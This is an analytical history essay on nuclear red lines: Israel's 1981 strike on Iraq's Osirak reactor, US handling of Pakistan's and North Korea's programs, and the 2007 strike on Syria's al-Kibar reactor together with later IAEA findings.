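American diplomats kept pressing France and Italy, and Lewis briefed Begin again in December. The exchanges lapsed when Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter. Work on the reactor resumed in early 1981. The Israeli raid in June took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

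### A trigger that Iraq could not see

Israel's deadline for attacking was the day the reactor would start up. Israeli military leaders argued that they would lose their chance after that, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive fallout. Lewis understood that the reactor would be ready as soon as more fuel arrived. The American physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, rejected the claim that an attack on a running reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad, but the deadline depended on what Israel's leaders believed. They set it according to when the consequences of an attack would become unacceptable, while Iraq was still far from having enough plutonium for a bomb.

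Israeli leaders may also have believed that a bomb was closer than it was. Time's *Attack* reported that intelligence officers warned ministers in the fall of 1980 that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small weapons within a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the fact that Iraq had 12.5 kilograms of fuel and a reactor that wasn't running. Lewis thought the timing also reflected Begin's wish to send Syria a message about its missiles in Lebanon and, to some extent, the Israeli election three weeks later.

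Iraq could hardly have stayed below this trigger on purpose. Begin gave his clearest warnings privately to Washington. Iraqi officials could tell from the sabotage and a wave of press stories in mid-1980 that Israel objected to the reactor, but not that start-up was the deadline. Even if they had known, they would have had to leave an expensive reactor idle or renegotiate the whole project to avoid the trigger.

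Following the rules did not protect Iraq either. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) asserted that the reactor's real purpose was to make bombs for use against Israel. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, whom Gruemm quotes, argued more carefully that the safeguards were good as long as a state respected them, but that a state could leave the NPT at three months' notice. On this view, Israel could infer little from Iraq's compliance in 1981 about what Iraq would do with a working reactor and several years' experience of running it. Gruemm accepted that detection was not enough and that a cheater also had to expect punishment.

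Israel faced few consequences for the attack. The UN Security Council condemned it as a "serious threat to the entire safeguards regime" (London Review of Books, 1991). The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s but resumed them within months. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), Washington softened its response partly because officials realized that the Carter administration had anticipated the attack.

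### Was Iraq hedging?

American officials thought Iraq was hedging. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that Washington had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons. But the program was bigger and faster than Iraq appeared to need, and American officials believed it was meant to give the government the option of building them. Bowen and Moran make the same comparison between a program and a state's needs when they judge whether the state is hedging. Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor and its refusal of Caramel fuel also fit that interpretation.

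In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found less of a strategy. The article concludes that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the strike. Fields quotes its description of Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

Reiter, however, reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear physicist. Other Iraqi scientists and a former weapons inspector have questioned Hamza's reliability. If Saddam did give the order, he does not seem to have treated it as urgent. His government had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979, and Saddam did not bring him back to work until after the strike.

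Saddam probably wanted a bomb, or at least the option of building one, but had no settled plan for getting there. He was hedging only in a loose sense, and there is no sign that he had chosen a level at which to stop.

### The program after the strike

In September 1981 Iraq set up a separate, secret weapons program with its own staff and ample money, according to Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in the New Statesman. Jafar joined the program and later ran it. Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come partly from Hamza, so the exact scale is doubtful, but other Iraqi scientists also describe a large expansion.

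The scientists chose a uranium bomb and pursued several methods of enrichment at once, including centrifuges and electromagnetic separation. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ions curve more sharply. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq also began planning a secret plutonium reactor under the name Project 182. It largely abandoned the project in 1988, before the work had advanced beyond theoretical studies.

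The secret program made slow progress. According to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 and knew by 1987 that they would miss the deadline, but none of them wanted to tell him. When they blamed another agency for the delay, Saddam put that agency's head, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, in charge of the program. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere.

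By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a plant with 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The former inspector David Albright estimated that by also using electromagnetic separation, Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that month led to the 1991 war, after which UN inspectors discovered the program and dismantled it. The inspectors found no proof that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-grade material, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The common claim that they found Iraq close to a bomb is true only in the sense that a few more years of work might have been enough. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program would most likely have succeeded in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

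### Why the later work was harder to see

A large reactor is hard to hide. It needs a distinctive building and a way to get rid of heat, and Iraq's also needed foreign fuel and staff. Centrifuges can fit in an ordinary industrial building. A government that still wants a bomb after losing a reactor has good reason to switch to equipment that the attacker is less likely to find, even if building a bomb that way takes longer.

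Iraq also learned from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to disperse and disguise its plants and mask heat from reconnaissance. The KGB showed Iraqis how to build walls that would blow away in an attack, leaving the rest of the structure ready for quick repair.

Iraq's membership of the NPT helped hide its covert program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in, arguing that enemies would treat withdrawal as proof of his intentions. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. CIA analysts noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy. But in June 1983, 21 months after the covert program began, they still reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*.

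In the earlier model, the strike lowered the state's capability but made the enforcer's estimate of it less accurate. Israel destroyed the reactor it could see and became worse at judging what Iraq built next. An enforcer in that position may take the lack of visible activity as a sign that the strike worked, even though the target has more reason to build a bomb quickly.

Inspections can also lead states to work in secret. Hamza said that Iraq had decided on a small secret reactor because IAEA restrictions were too tight. Reiter considers the possibility that successful inspections would eventually have driven Iraq to secrecy anyway, but argues that the strike probably made this happen sooner.

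### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

The best argument for the strike is that Osirak could have given Iraq the material for a bomb years before its enrichment program could. If the reactor had started up at the beginning of 1982 and made plutonium without interruption, it would have produced 8 kilograms by the end of 1983 on the French estimate, or by the end of 1989 on the CIA's lower estimate of its output. The enrichment program would not have supplied a bomb's worth of uranium until 1993 at the earliest. In 2004 Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to rely on enrichment, whose engineering problems it never solved. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder and slower.

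This argument holds only if Iraq had escaped or defied the inspectors. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid in 1980, although some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq had also agreed to let French technicians inspect the reactor, but only until 1989. Roger Richter, a former inspector, complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976 and that they had to give advance notice. Gruemm replied that Richter had never been to Iraq and had ignored how visible any plutonium production would be.

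Iraq's later behavior gives the worry some support. According to an account published by the Arms Control Association, after the strike Iraq secretly irradiated uranium in its Soviet-supplied reactor, which the IAEA inspected, and extracted plutonium in the Italian laboratory. After invading Kuwait, it also launched a crash program to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, including the roughly 12 kilograms from France, which had survived the Israeli bombing. If Osirak had run through the 1980s on the original fuel, Saddam might have had far more material to seize in 1990.

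Reiter doubts that he would have. France might well have supplied only Caramel once it was available, and after the strike it insisted on Caramel for any rebuilt reactor. Reiter also argues that Tamsett's estimate of Osirak's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far too high. A bomb also needs explosive lenses to compress the core and a device to start the chain reaction, and by 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not fully worked out either. The smaller program that existed before the strike seems unlikely to have solved these problems sooner.

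The strike probably hastened Saddam's decision to build a bomb and closed off one possible source of material for it. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb is less certain. It may have done so by removing the reactor, if Saddam would have started a serious program within a few years anyway, perhaps because of the war with Iran. If he would instead have continued under inspection without a serious program, the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

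Iraqi records from before June 1981 would be the best evidence. An order to design a weapon, a budget for it, or a plan for getting plutonium past the inspectors would strengthen the case for the strike. The date of the first plans for a secret reactor matters for the same reason. Hamza implied that such plans existed by 1981, but Iraqi officials told inspectors that the plans came later. French records might show whether France would have insisted on Caramel, or cut off fuel to an important oil supplier, if Israel had not attacked. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 doesn't settle the question, because both sides can explain it.

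## Pakistan and North Korea cross lines that were not enforced

In September 1981, three months after Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's reactor, the United States announced that it would sell F-16s to Pakistan, which was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Over the next decade, Washington told Pakistan how far its nuclear program could go. Pakistan enriched uranium far beyond the limit it had promised to keep, yet American aid continued until 1990. North Korea later separated plutonium for bombs despite American warnings, and no country attacked it.

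The enforcer's potential losses from a strike help explain both outcomes. In the earlier example, the enforcer would lose 90 units if a hostile state got the bomb. If it would lose 100 by striking, it should hold back even when it is certain that the bomb is coming. A state that understands this has little reason to respect the enforcer's red line, however clear it is. If this is right, states should adjust to the punishment they expect, regardless of the announced limit.

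### What Washington asked of Pakistan

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its enrichment plant broke no treaty. But an American law, the Symington amendment of 1976, barred aid to countries outside the treaty that started enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter cut off aid in April 1979. Pakistan kept building the plant. Its officials insisted on their country's "unfettered right" to do as it wished, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

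By June the State Department thought it had "reached a dead end". Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that the department no longer expected to reverse the enrichment program. By September officials were seeking only a promise that Pakistan would not test a bomb or pass the technology to others.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for now. Congress later waived the Symington amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb. Pakistan received a $3.2 billion aid package, followed by another $4 billion for 1988 to 1993, according to MERIP's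 *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988).

In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters had evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia denied it, and Walters reported that Zia either didn't know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" Walters had ever met. That December Reagan told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess plutonium outside them.

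The list left out enrichment, which was Pakistan's main route to a bomb. In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, and Washington decided to hold him to it. Even within that limit, Pakistan could have done about 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Its only power reactor ran on natural uranium, so the country had no obvious civilian need for enriched uranium.

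American officials could not agree on what to threaten. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) recounts that the Pentagon favored a vague warning of the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to say plainly that aid would end. He argued that softer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began to stockpile weapons.

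In his letter of September 12, 1984, Reagan wrote that enrichment above 5 percent would have the same implications for the security relationship as the acts he had already forbidden. He did not say that aid would stop. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device, but he did not mention the 5 percent limit. Four months later the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

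### The Pressler amendment

Cutting off aid would have hurt the United States as well as Pakistan. In September 1985 CIA analysts predicted that Zia would respond by reducing support for the Afghan resistance and speeding up work on a bomb, and that he might even fall from power. Some officials also believed that American weapons would make Pakistan feel safe enough to do without nuclear ones, so they saw continued aid as a nonproliferation policy.

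Many in Congress were less patient, and in 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to make aid conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its supporters won a weaker version, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

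Under this wording, a president could know that Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium and still approve the aid, as long as he could say Pakistan had no finished device. Outsiders would find that claim difficult to disprove, because a government can store a bomb's core and its explosives separately. The law also left that judgment to a president who wanted the aid to continue.

In June 1986 Adelman told the White House that Pakistan had broken the 5 percent limit and was producing uranium enriched enough for one or more bombs. He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and would conclude that he could lie with impunity. The next month Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington and publicly reaffirmed the limit. State Department officials calculated that Kahuta, at full capacity, could produce enough uranium for several bombs a year, but they still judged that Pakistan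 had no device. Reagan signed the certification that fall. A press report preserved in CIA files put Kahuta's enrichment level at 93.5 percent.

A smuggling case in 1987 made the violations harder to ignore. In July American customs officers arrested Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges. In August the diplomat Michael Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and said Washington would have to accept his word, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). On December 17 a jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan told Congress the same day that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

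Another law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to any recipient that illegally sought American goods for a bomb. In January 1988 Reagan invoked it, then waived the cutoff for national security reasons. Representative James Leach had predicted the waiver, saying the amendment put so much pressure on the administration that one was "virtually inevitable", and he had suggested cutting only part of the aid. A smaller penalty would have done less damage to the Afghan war effort, so Zia might have had more reason to expect the United States to impose it.

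Pakistan did face a brief penalty during this period. The Symington waiver expired in the fall of 1987, and MERIP reports that aid stopped for six weeks that winter. But Congress renewed the waiver, and aid resumed even though Pakistan had not stopped enriching uranium.

Zia repeatedly assured Washington that he would not "embarrass" the administration, which suggests he thought this was the real limit. A nuclear test would have embarrassed it badly, because Congress had made clear that aid would stop, but secret enrichment could be denied. In early 1987 Zia said publicly that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished, which worried American officials, but he did not say it had built one.

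| American limit | Set in | What Pakistan did | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment above 5% | 1984 | Crossed it by June 1986 at the latest | Complaints, while aid continued |
| No assembled device | 1982 | Date uncertain; Washington stopped vouching for compliance in 1990 | Aid cutoff |
| No nuclear test | 1982 | Kept it until May 1998 | Sanctions, partly eased that November |
| No reprocessing outside safeguards | 1982 | Apparently kept it through the 1980s | None needed |
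| No transfer of bomb technology | 1982 | A Pakistani network sold centrifuge technology to Iran from 1987 | None at the time |

The date of the first assembled device is uncertain partly because the intelligence was poor. In December 1985 an informant claimed that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October, and American analysts were still trying to confirm the claim. Responsibility for the sales to Iran is also disputed. A. Q. Khan, who ran the Kahuta plant, organized them, but it is unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales or approved them.

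### The cutoff of 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989) certified again that Pakistan had no nuclear device. A year later President Bush refused to certify this. Pakistan stood to lose about $500 million in aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid*, and the administration was reportedly asking Congress for a six-month reprieve. Pakistan also did not receive 28 F-16s it had ordered.

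Washington may have enforced its line only once it no longer needed Pakistan. The law described security assistance as a way to help Pakistan deal with the Soviet presence in Afghanistan. American officials later denied the connection and said that decisive evidence about the program had arrived only in July 1990. But they admitted that Pakistan had probably crossed some earlier red lines before the 1989 certification. The new evidence may explain why Bush acted in 1990, but not why strong evidence of weapons-grade enrichment had brought so little punishment since 1986.

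The aid cutoff seems to have changed Pakistan's behavior. Pakistani officials later told the American envoy Reginald Bartholomew that they had stopped producing highly enriched uranium, one of three conditions for restoring aid. They said domestic politics prevented them from meeting another, destroying their bomb cores, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), which summarizes a British diplomatic document. If the claim was true, the cutoff achieved a halt that years of warnings had not. But Pakistan already had the cores and would not give them up.

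### Why Pakistan tested in 1998

India conducted five nuclear tests on May 11 and 13, 1998. President Clinton sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to persuade Pakistan not to follow, and observers expected him to offer to settle the dispute over the F-16s. Pakistan announced five tests on May 28 and another on May 30.

India's tests changed Pakistan's calculation, although the American position on testing stayed the same. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* explains that Pakistan's leaders knew they had the most to lose by testing first. After India had tested, they could hope for a more sympathetic reaction, while holding back would have been very damaging at home. Washington also had less aid left to withdraw, having cut off most of it eight years earlier. So Pakistan probably expected a milder punishment than before, and it also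 had more to gain by testing. Because a state weighs the expected punishment against the gain, a penalty that once deterred it may later be too small.

India, like the United States, was a possible enforcer. In August 1984 a CIA official warned that an Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites was a near-term possibility. In September American diplomats had talking points that described such an attack as likely at some point. India never struck. American analysts thought it feared Pakistan's air defenses, radioactive fallout and Chinese intervention. They also expected that Pakistan would retaliate against India's nuclear facilities and that a full-scale war would follow.

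### North Korea and the price of a strike

North Korea relied even more heavily on the fear of such a war. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but their samples indicated several operations, so North Korea might have been hiding more plutonium. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

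That November President Clinton said North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor, which destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly four to six bombs, and American officials now regarded reprocessing them as the act most likely to lead to war.

Defense Secretary William Perry had his staff prepare a strike on Yongbyon. He was confident it would destroy the site without spreading much radiation. The greater danger was North Korea's response. Seoul lies about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of some of the artillery North Korea had massed there. General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in South Korea, estimated that a full-scale war could kill a million people and cause a trillion dollars in economic damage.

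Estimates of casualties from the artillery alone are much lower, ranging from thousands to more than 100,000. North Korea might not have retaliated, since a full-scale war would probably have ended its regime. But Clinton could not count on that, and South Korea, whose people would have suffered the most, opposed a strike. Perry recommended starting with sanctions and sending more troops. North Korea replied that it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

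On June 16 Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter that he would freeze the program while the two governments negotiated.

### A freeze below the trigger

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and let inspectors watch the fuel rods in storage. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first of these reactors was ready.

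North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until the new reactors were well advanced. It kept the rods and the means to extract their plutonium, but it stopped short of the step that American officials had treated as the trigger. This looks like a state adjusting to an enforcer's limit, but North Korea was also getting oil, reactors and direct talks with Washington. It may have stopped because of the threat, these benefits or both, and we cannot say how much each mattered without records of Kim's reasoning.

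The agreement broke down in October 2002, when American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. Khan's network had supplied some of the technology. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted the program, which the officials later denied. The consortium suspended the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Later that year it said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods.

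These rods had nearly caused a war in 1994. This time the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, did not attack North Korea. In May 2003 President George W. Bush and South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, declared that they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but did not say what they would do about them. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006. The explosion was small, probably less than a kiloton. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, and Bush warned that Washington would regard any transfer of nuclear weapons or material to others as a grave threat. Four months later the United States joined an agreement to send North Korea more fuel oil if it shut Yongbyon down again.

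Yongbyon in 1994 was vulnerable much as Osirak was in 1981, because each program's plutonium route depended on a known site that aircraft could destroy. But Iraq was already fighting Iran and had few ways to retaliate against Israel. North Korea's artillery and army, built for other reasons long before it could make a bomb, protected its nuclear program while the program was still easy to destroy. A state that expects its nuclear program to provide this kind of protection has to survive without it while the program is being developed.

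### What the enforcer stood to lose

Pakistan and North Korea were both risky to punish, for different reasons. Punishing Pakistan in the 1980s would have endangered the war effort against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Pakistan's protection weakened when the Soviet army left. North Korea could threaten Seoul for as long as its artillery stayed in place. A state that is safe because the enforcer needs its help should therefore worry more about the future than one that can retaliate.

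The United States could also punish Pakistan without risking a war, by cutting off aid and aircraft. It had much less to withdraw from North Korea, which depended on China for food and fuel. China could have applied far more economic pressure but was reluctant to, because it feared that North Korea's collapse would send refugees across its border and bring American troops closer.

In both cases, when Washington failed to prevent one step, it turned to preventing the next. It retreated from opposing Pakistan's enrichment to opposing a test, and from trying to prevent a North Korean bomb to trying to prevent its sale. Each retreat may have been sensible, since Washington still wanted to prevent further harm, but it also gave the target evidence that the next line might move too. Dawn's *Islamabad’s PNE gossip* argues that Pakistan learned this as early as the Carter years, when it used talk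 of a "peaceful" nuclear explosion to bargain for aid and found that American nonproliferation policy was flexible.

### Did pressure slow the programs?

Historians disagree about how hard Washington tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear program. Cavanna argues that American leaders consistently put other strategic goals first and inadvertently encouraged nuclear proliferation in South Asia. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) find that Washington tried to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, to prevent testing and further steps toward a usable weapon, contrary to the common view that it did little. Both can be right, because a government can pursue a goal for years and still give it up whenever it conflicts with a more important one.

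Export controls probably caused some delay. In 1981 State Department analysts thought Kahuta might produce enough material for a test by 1983. By mid-1984 the best technical estimate was that it would take at least two more years. In June 1986 Adelman reported that it had succeeded, about three years later than first forecast. American officials believed that blocking purchases could set the program back, but the analysts may simply have underestimated how hard centrifuges are to run.

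Pakistan did not test for some twelve years after it had the material to do so, which is the best evidence that threats worked. As early as January 1983, a newspaper report in Papers Past attributed Zia's lack of interest in testing mostly to the $3 billion in aid and the 40 F-16s he stood to lose. Washington could overlook enrichment but not a test, so Zia had good reason to believe he would lose both if he tested.

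But Pakistan may not have given up much by waiting. Notes on a State Department paper from 1985 suggest that American weapons experts thought Pakistan could be highly confident in a bomb without a full nuclear test. Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, had told American officials in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it. India was not testing either, and when it later did, Pakistan followed 17 days afterward. Pakistani records from the 1980s might show whether Zia's government wanted to test and held back to keep the aid, or saw no need to test unless India did.

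The evidence from North Korea is stronger, because inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plants were idle. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so eight years of operation would have produced some 48 kilograms, enough for six bombs by the IAEA's measure. The two unfinished reactors would have added far more, and North Korea never completed them. But the freeze left the original fuel rods in the country, and within months of expelling the inspectors, North Korea was extracting plutonium from them for its first bombs.

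## Syria and the hidden reactor at al-Kibar

North Korean nuclear specialists began working with Syria in the late 1990s, according to American intelligence. At the time, the United States was sending North Korea fuel oil in exchange for a freeze at Yongbyon. The collaboration produced a reactor much like Yongbyon's, near al-Kibar in Syria's eastern desert. Syria belonged to the NPT and should have declared the reactor to the IAEA, but kept it secret. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, shortly before it could start up.

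### A reactor disguised as an ordinary building

Syria had first tried to buy reactors openly. President Hafez al-Assad sought research reactors from Argentina and Russia in the 1990s, but American pressure ended both deals, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012). In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials dated the start of Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea to about 1997. Construction at al-Kibar probably began in 2001, a year after Assad's son Bashar succeeded him.

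The reactor was designed to run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA estimated its power at 25 megawatts or more, about the same as the small reactor at Yongbyon. At Yongbyon's rate of production, the Syrian reactor would have made enough plutonium for a bomb in 16 months. It had no power lines, and American analysts thought it was poorly suited to research.

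The reactor building at al-Kibar resembled the one at Yongbyon, which has a recognizable outline. Syria hid the resemblance by adding thin outer walls and a light false roof after finishing the main hall. The building stood in a canyon, partly below ground, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Syria also piped cooling water from the Euphrates to an underground tank and planned to return it to the river after use, so the site needed no telltale cooling tower.

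The disguise worked for about six years. By 2003 American analysts believed Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. In 2005 new information pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region, and a search of satellite images found a large building of unknown purpose. Its exterior was already complete, and nothing visible marked it as a reactor. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had missed it too, according to The Forward's *Israel’s Secret Raid On Syria’s North Korean-Made Nuclear Reactor*.

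In early March 2007, Mossad agents raided the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out. They took about three dozen photographs from his computer. These showed the inside of the building during construction, including the tubes for fuel and control rods. American analysts matched the windows, doors and a ventilation duct in the photographs with satellite images of al-Kibar. According to Makovsky, a CIA team that reviewed the evidence concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

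### Washington and Jerusalem disagree

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted to destroy the reactor before it started running, because bombing it later could contaminate the Euphrates. Israel had set the same deadline at Osirak. Olmert asked President George W. Bush to have American forces bomb the Syrian reactor.

The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told Bush in June that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. Officials believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it, but they called their confidence low because they had little direct evidence. They had not found a plant to make its fuel, a reprocessing plant to extract its plutonium, or any work on a warhead.

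With the mistaken intelligence about Iraq still fresh, Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless American intelligence agencies would say that this was a weapons program. At a meeting on June 17, only Vice President Dick Cheney favored an American strike, according to The JC's account of a book by Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser. The journalist Bob Woodward later wrote that Hayden had framed his findings to discourage a strike. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the deliberations, called Woodward's history of the episode "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011).

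On July 12 Bush decided to send Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. The ultimatum would have been a private red line, and Syria's answer would have shown whether it was willing to back down. Olmert rejected the plan because he expected Assad to stall until the reactor was running. Israel was also relying on surprise, so it could not give Syria a last chance to comply. Abrams asked what would stop Assad, once warned, from putting a kindergarten or anti-aircraft weapons near the site.

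The American and Israeli governments had the same photographs but faced different risks. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its officials feared a third war. Israeli leaders considered a Syrian bomb a threat to their country's existence, so they were willing to act on evidence that Bush thought too thin, and he did not try to stop them.

### Why everyone kept quiet

Israel chose a small air raid over a larger one or a ground attack. Eight fighters took off just before midnight on September 5, jammed Syria's air defenses and dropped 17 tons of explosives. The strike killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

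Israel said nothing publicly about the raid. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if Israel left him what its officials called a "zone of denial". If Israel had boasted of the raid, Assad would have faced pressure to respond and would have had to explain what the building was. Syria's news agency announced that Israeli planes had dropped munitions in deserted areas before air defenses drove them away. Assad later told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building.

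Other governments had to keep quiet too. Israel asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to protect the nuclear talks with North Korea, and she prevailed. The administration briefed 22 members of Congress that fall but did not speak publicly until April 2008, when it judged that the danger of Syrian retaliation had receded. Israel acknowledged the strike only in 2018.

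Syria never retaliated. Silence about the strike made it easier for Assad to hold back, though he might have done so anyway, since he had also stayed out of Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah.

It also gave him time to destroy evidence. Syrian crews removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins, blew up what was left of the building on October 10, and buried the remains. They later rerouted the cooling pipes toward a water treatment plant. The IAEA complained in 2011 that it had not received the information promptly and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

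### What inspectors established

Syria let inspectors visit al-Kibar for one day in June 2008. Their samples contained graphite and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria claimed the uranium came from Israeli missiles and the building had been a missile-related military site. The IAEA found both explanations unlikely. The pumps at the site, for example, could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

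Syria gave inspectors little more until 2024, when they took samples at three places connected with al-Kibar. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that they found many particles of natural uranium at one of the three, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Assad fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government agreed to cooperate fully.

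Meanwhile, Israel was watching a storage site known as Site 99. Israeli forces had bombed the entrances soon after Assad's fall to keep people out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Israel later threatened to bomb the site again unless someone removed the nuclear material inside. Syria's new officials told the Americans they had not known about the material. After American mediation, Syria disclosed it to the IAEA in a letter dated July 17, 2026. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited in August with inspectors, who had to tear down walls to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

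An American official had told Axios that the store included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The IAEA instead found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in finished fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Its September 1 report also confirmed that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor under construction and that a plant in Syria had made the fuel (described in Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tons of uranium, so Syria had roughly one full load for a reactor of that size.

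The CIA's low confidence in 2007 rested partly on its failure to find a fuel plant. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis could not see why that failure had reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where the plant was. He was right about the fuel plant. If the rods were ready by September 2007, lack of fuel would not have delayed the reactor's start.

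| American judgment in 2007 | Confidence | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Confirmed by the IAEA |
| North Korea helped build it | Medium | Design resembles Yongbyon's; North Korea's exact role still unclear |
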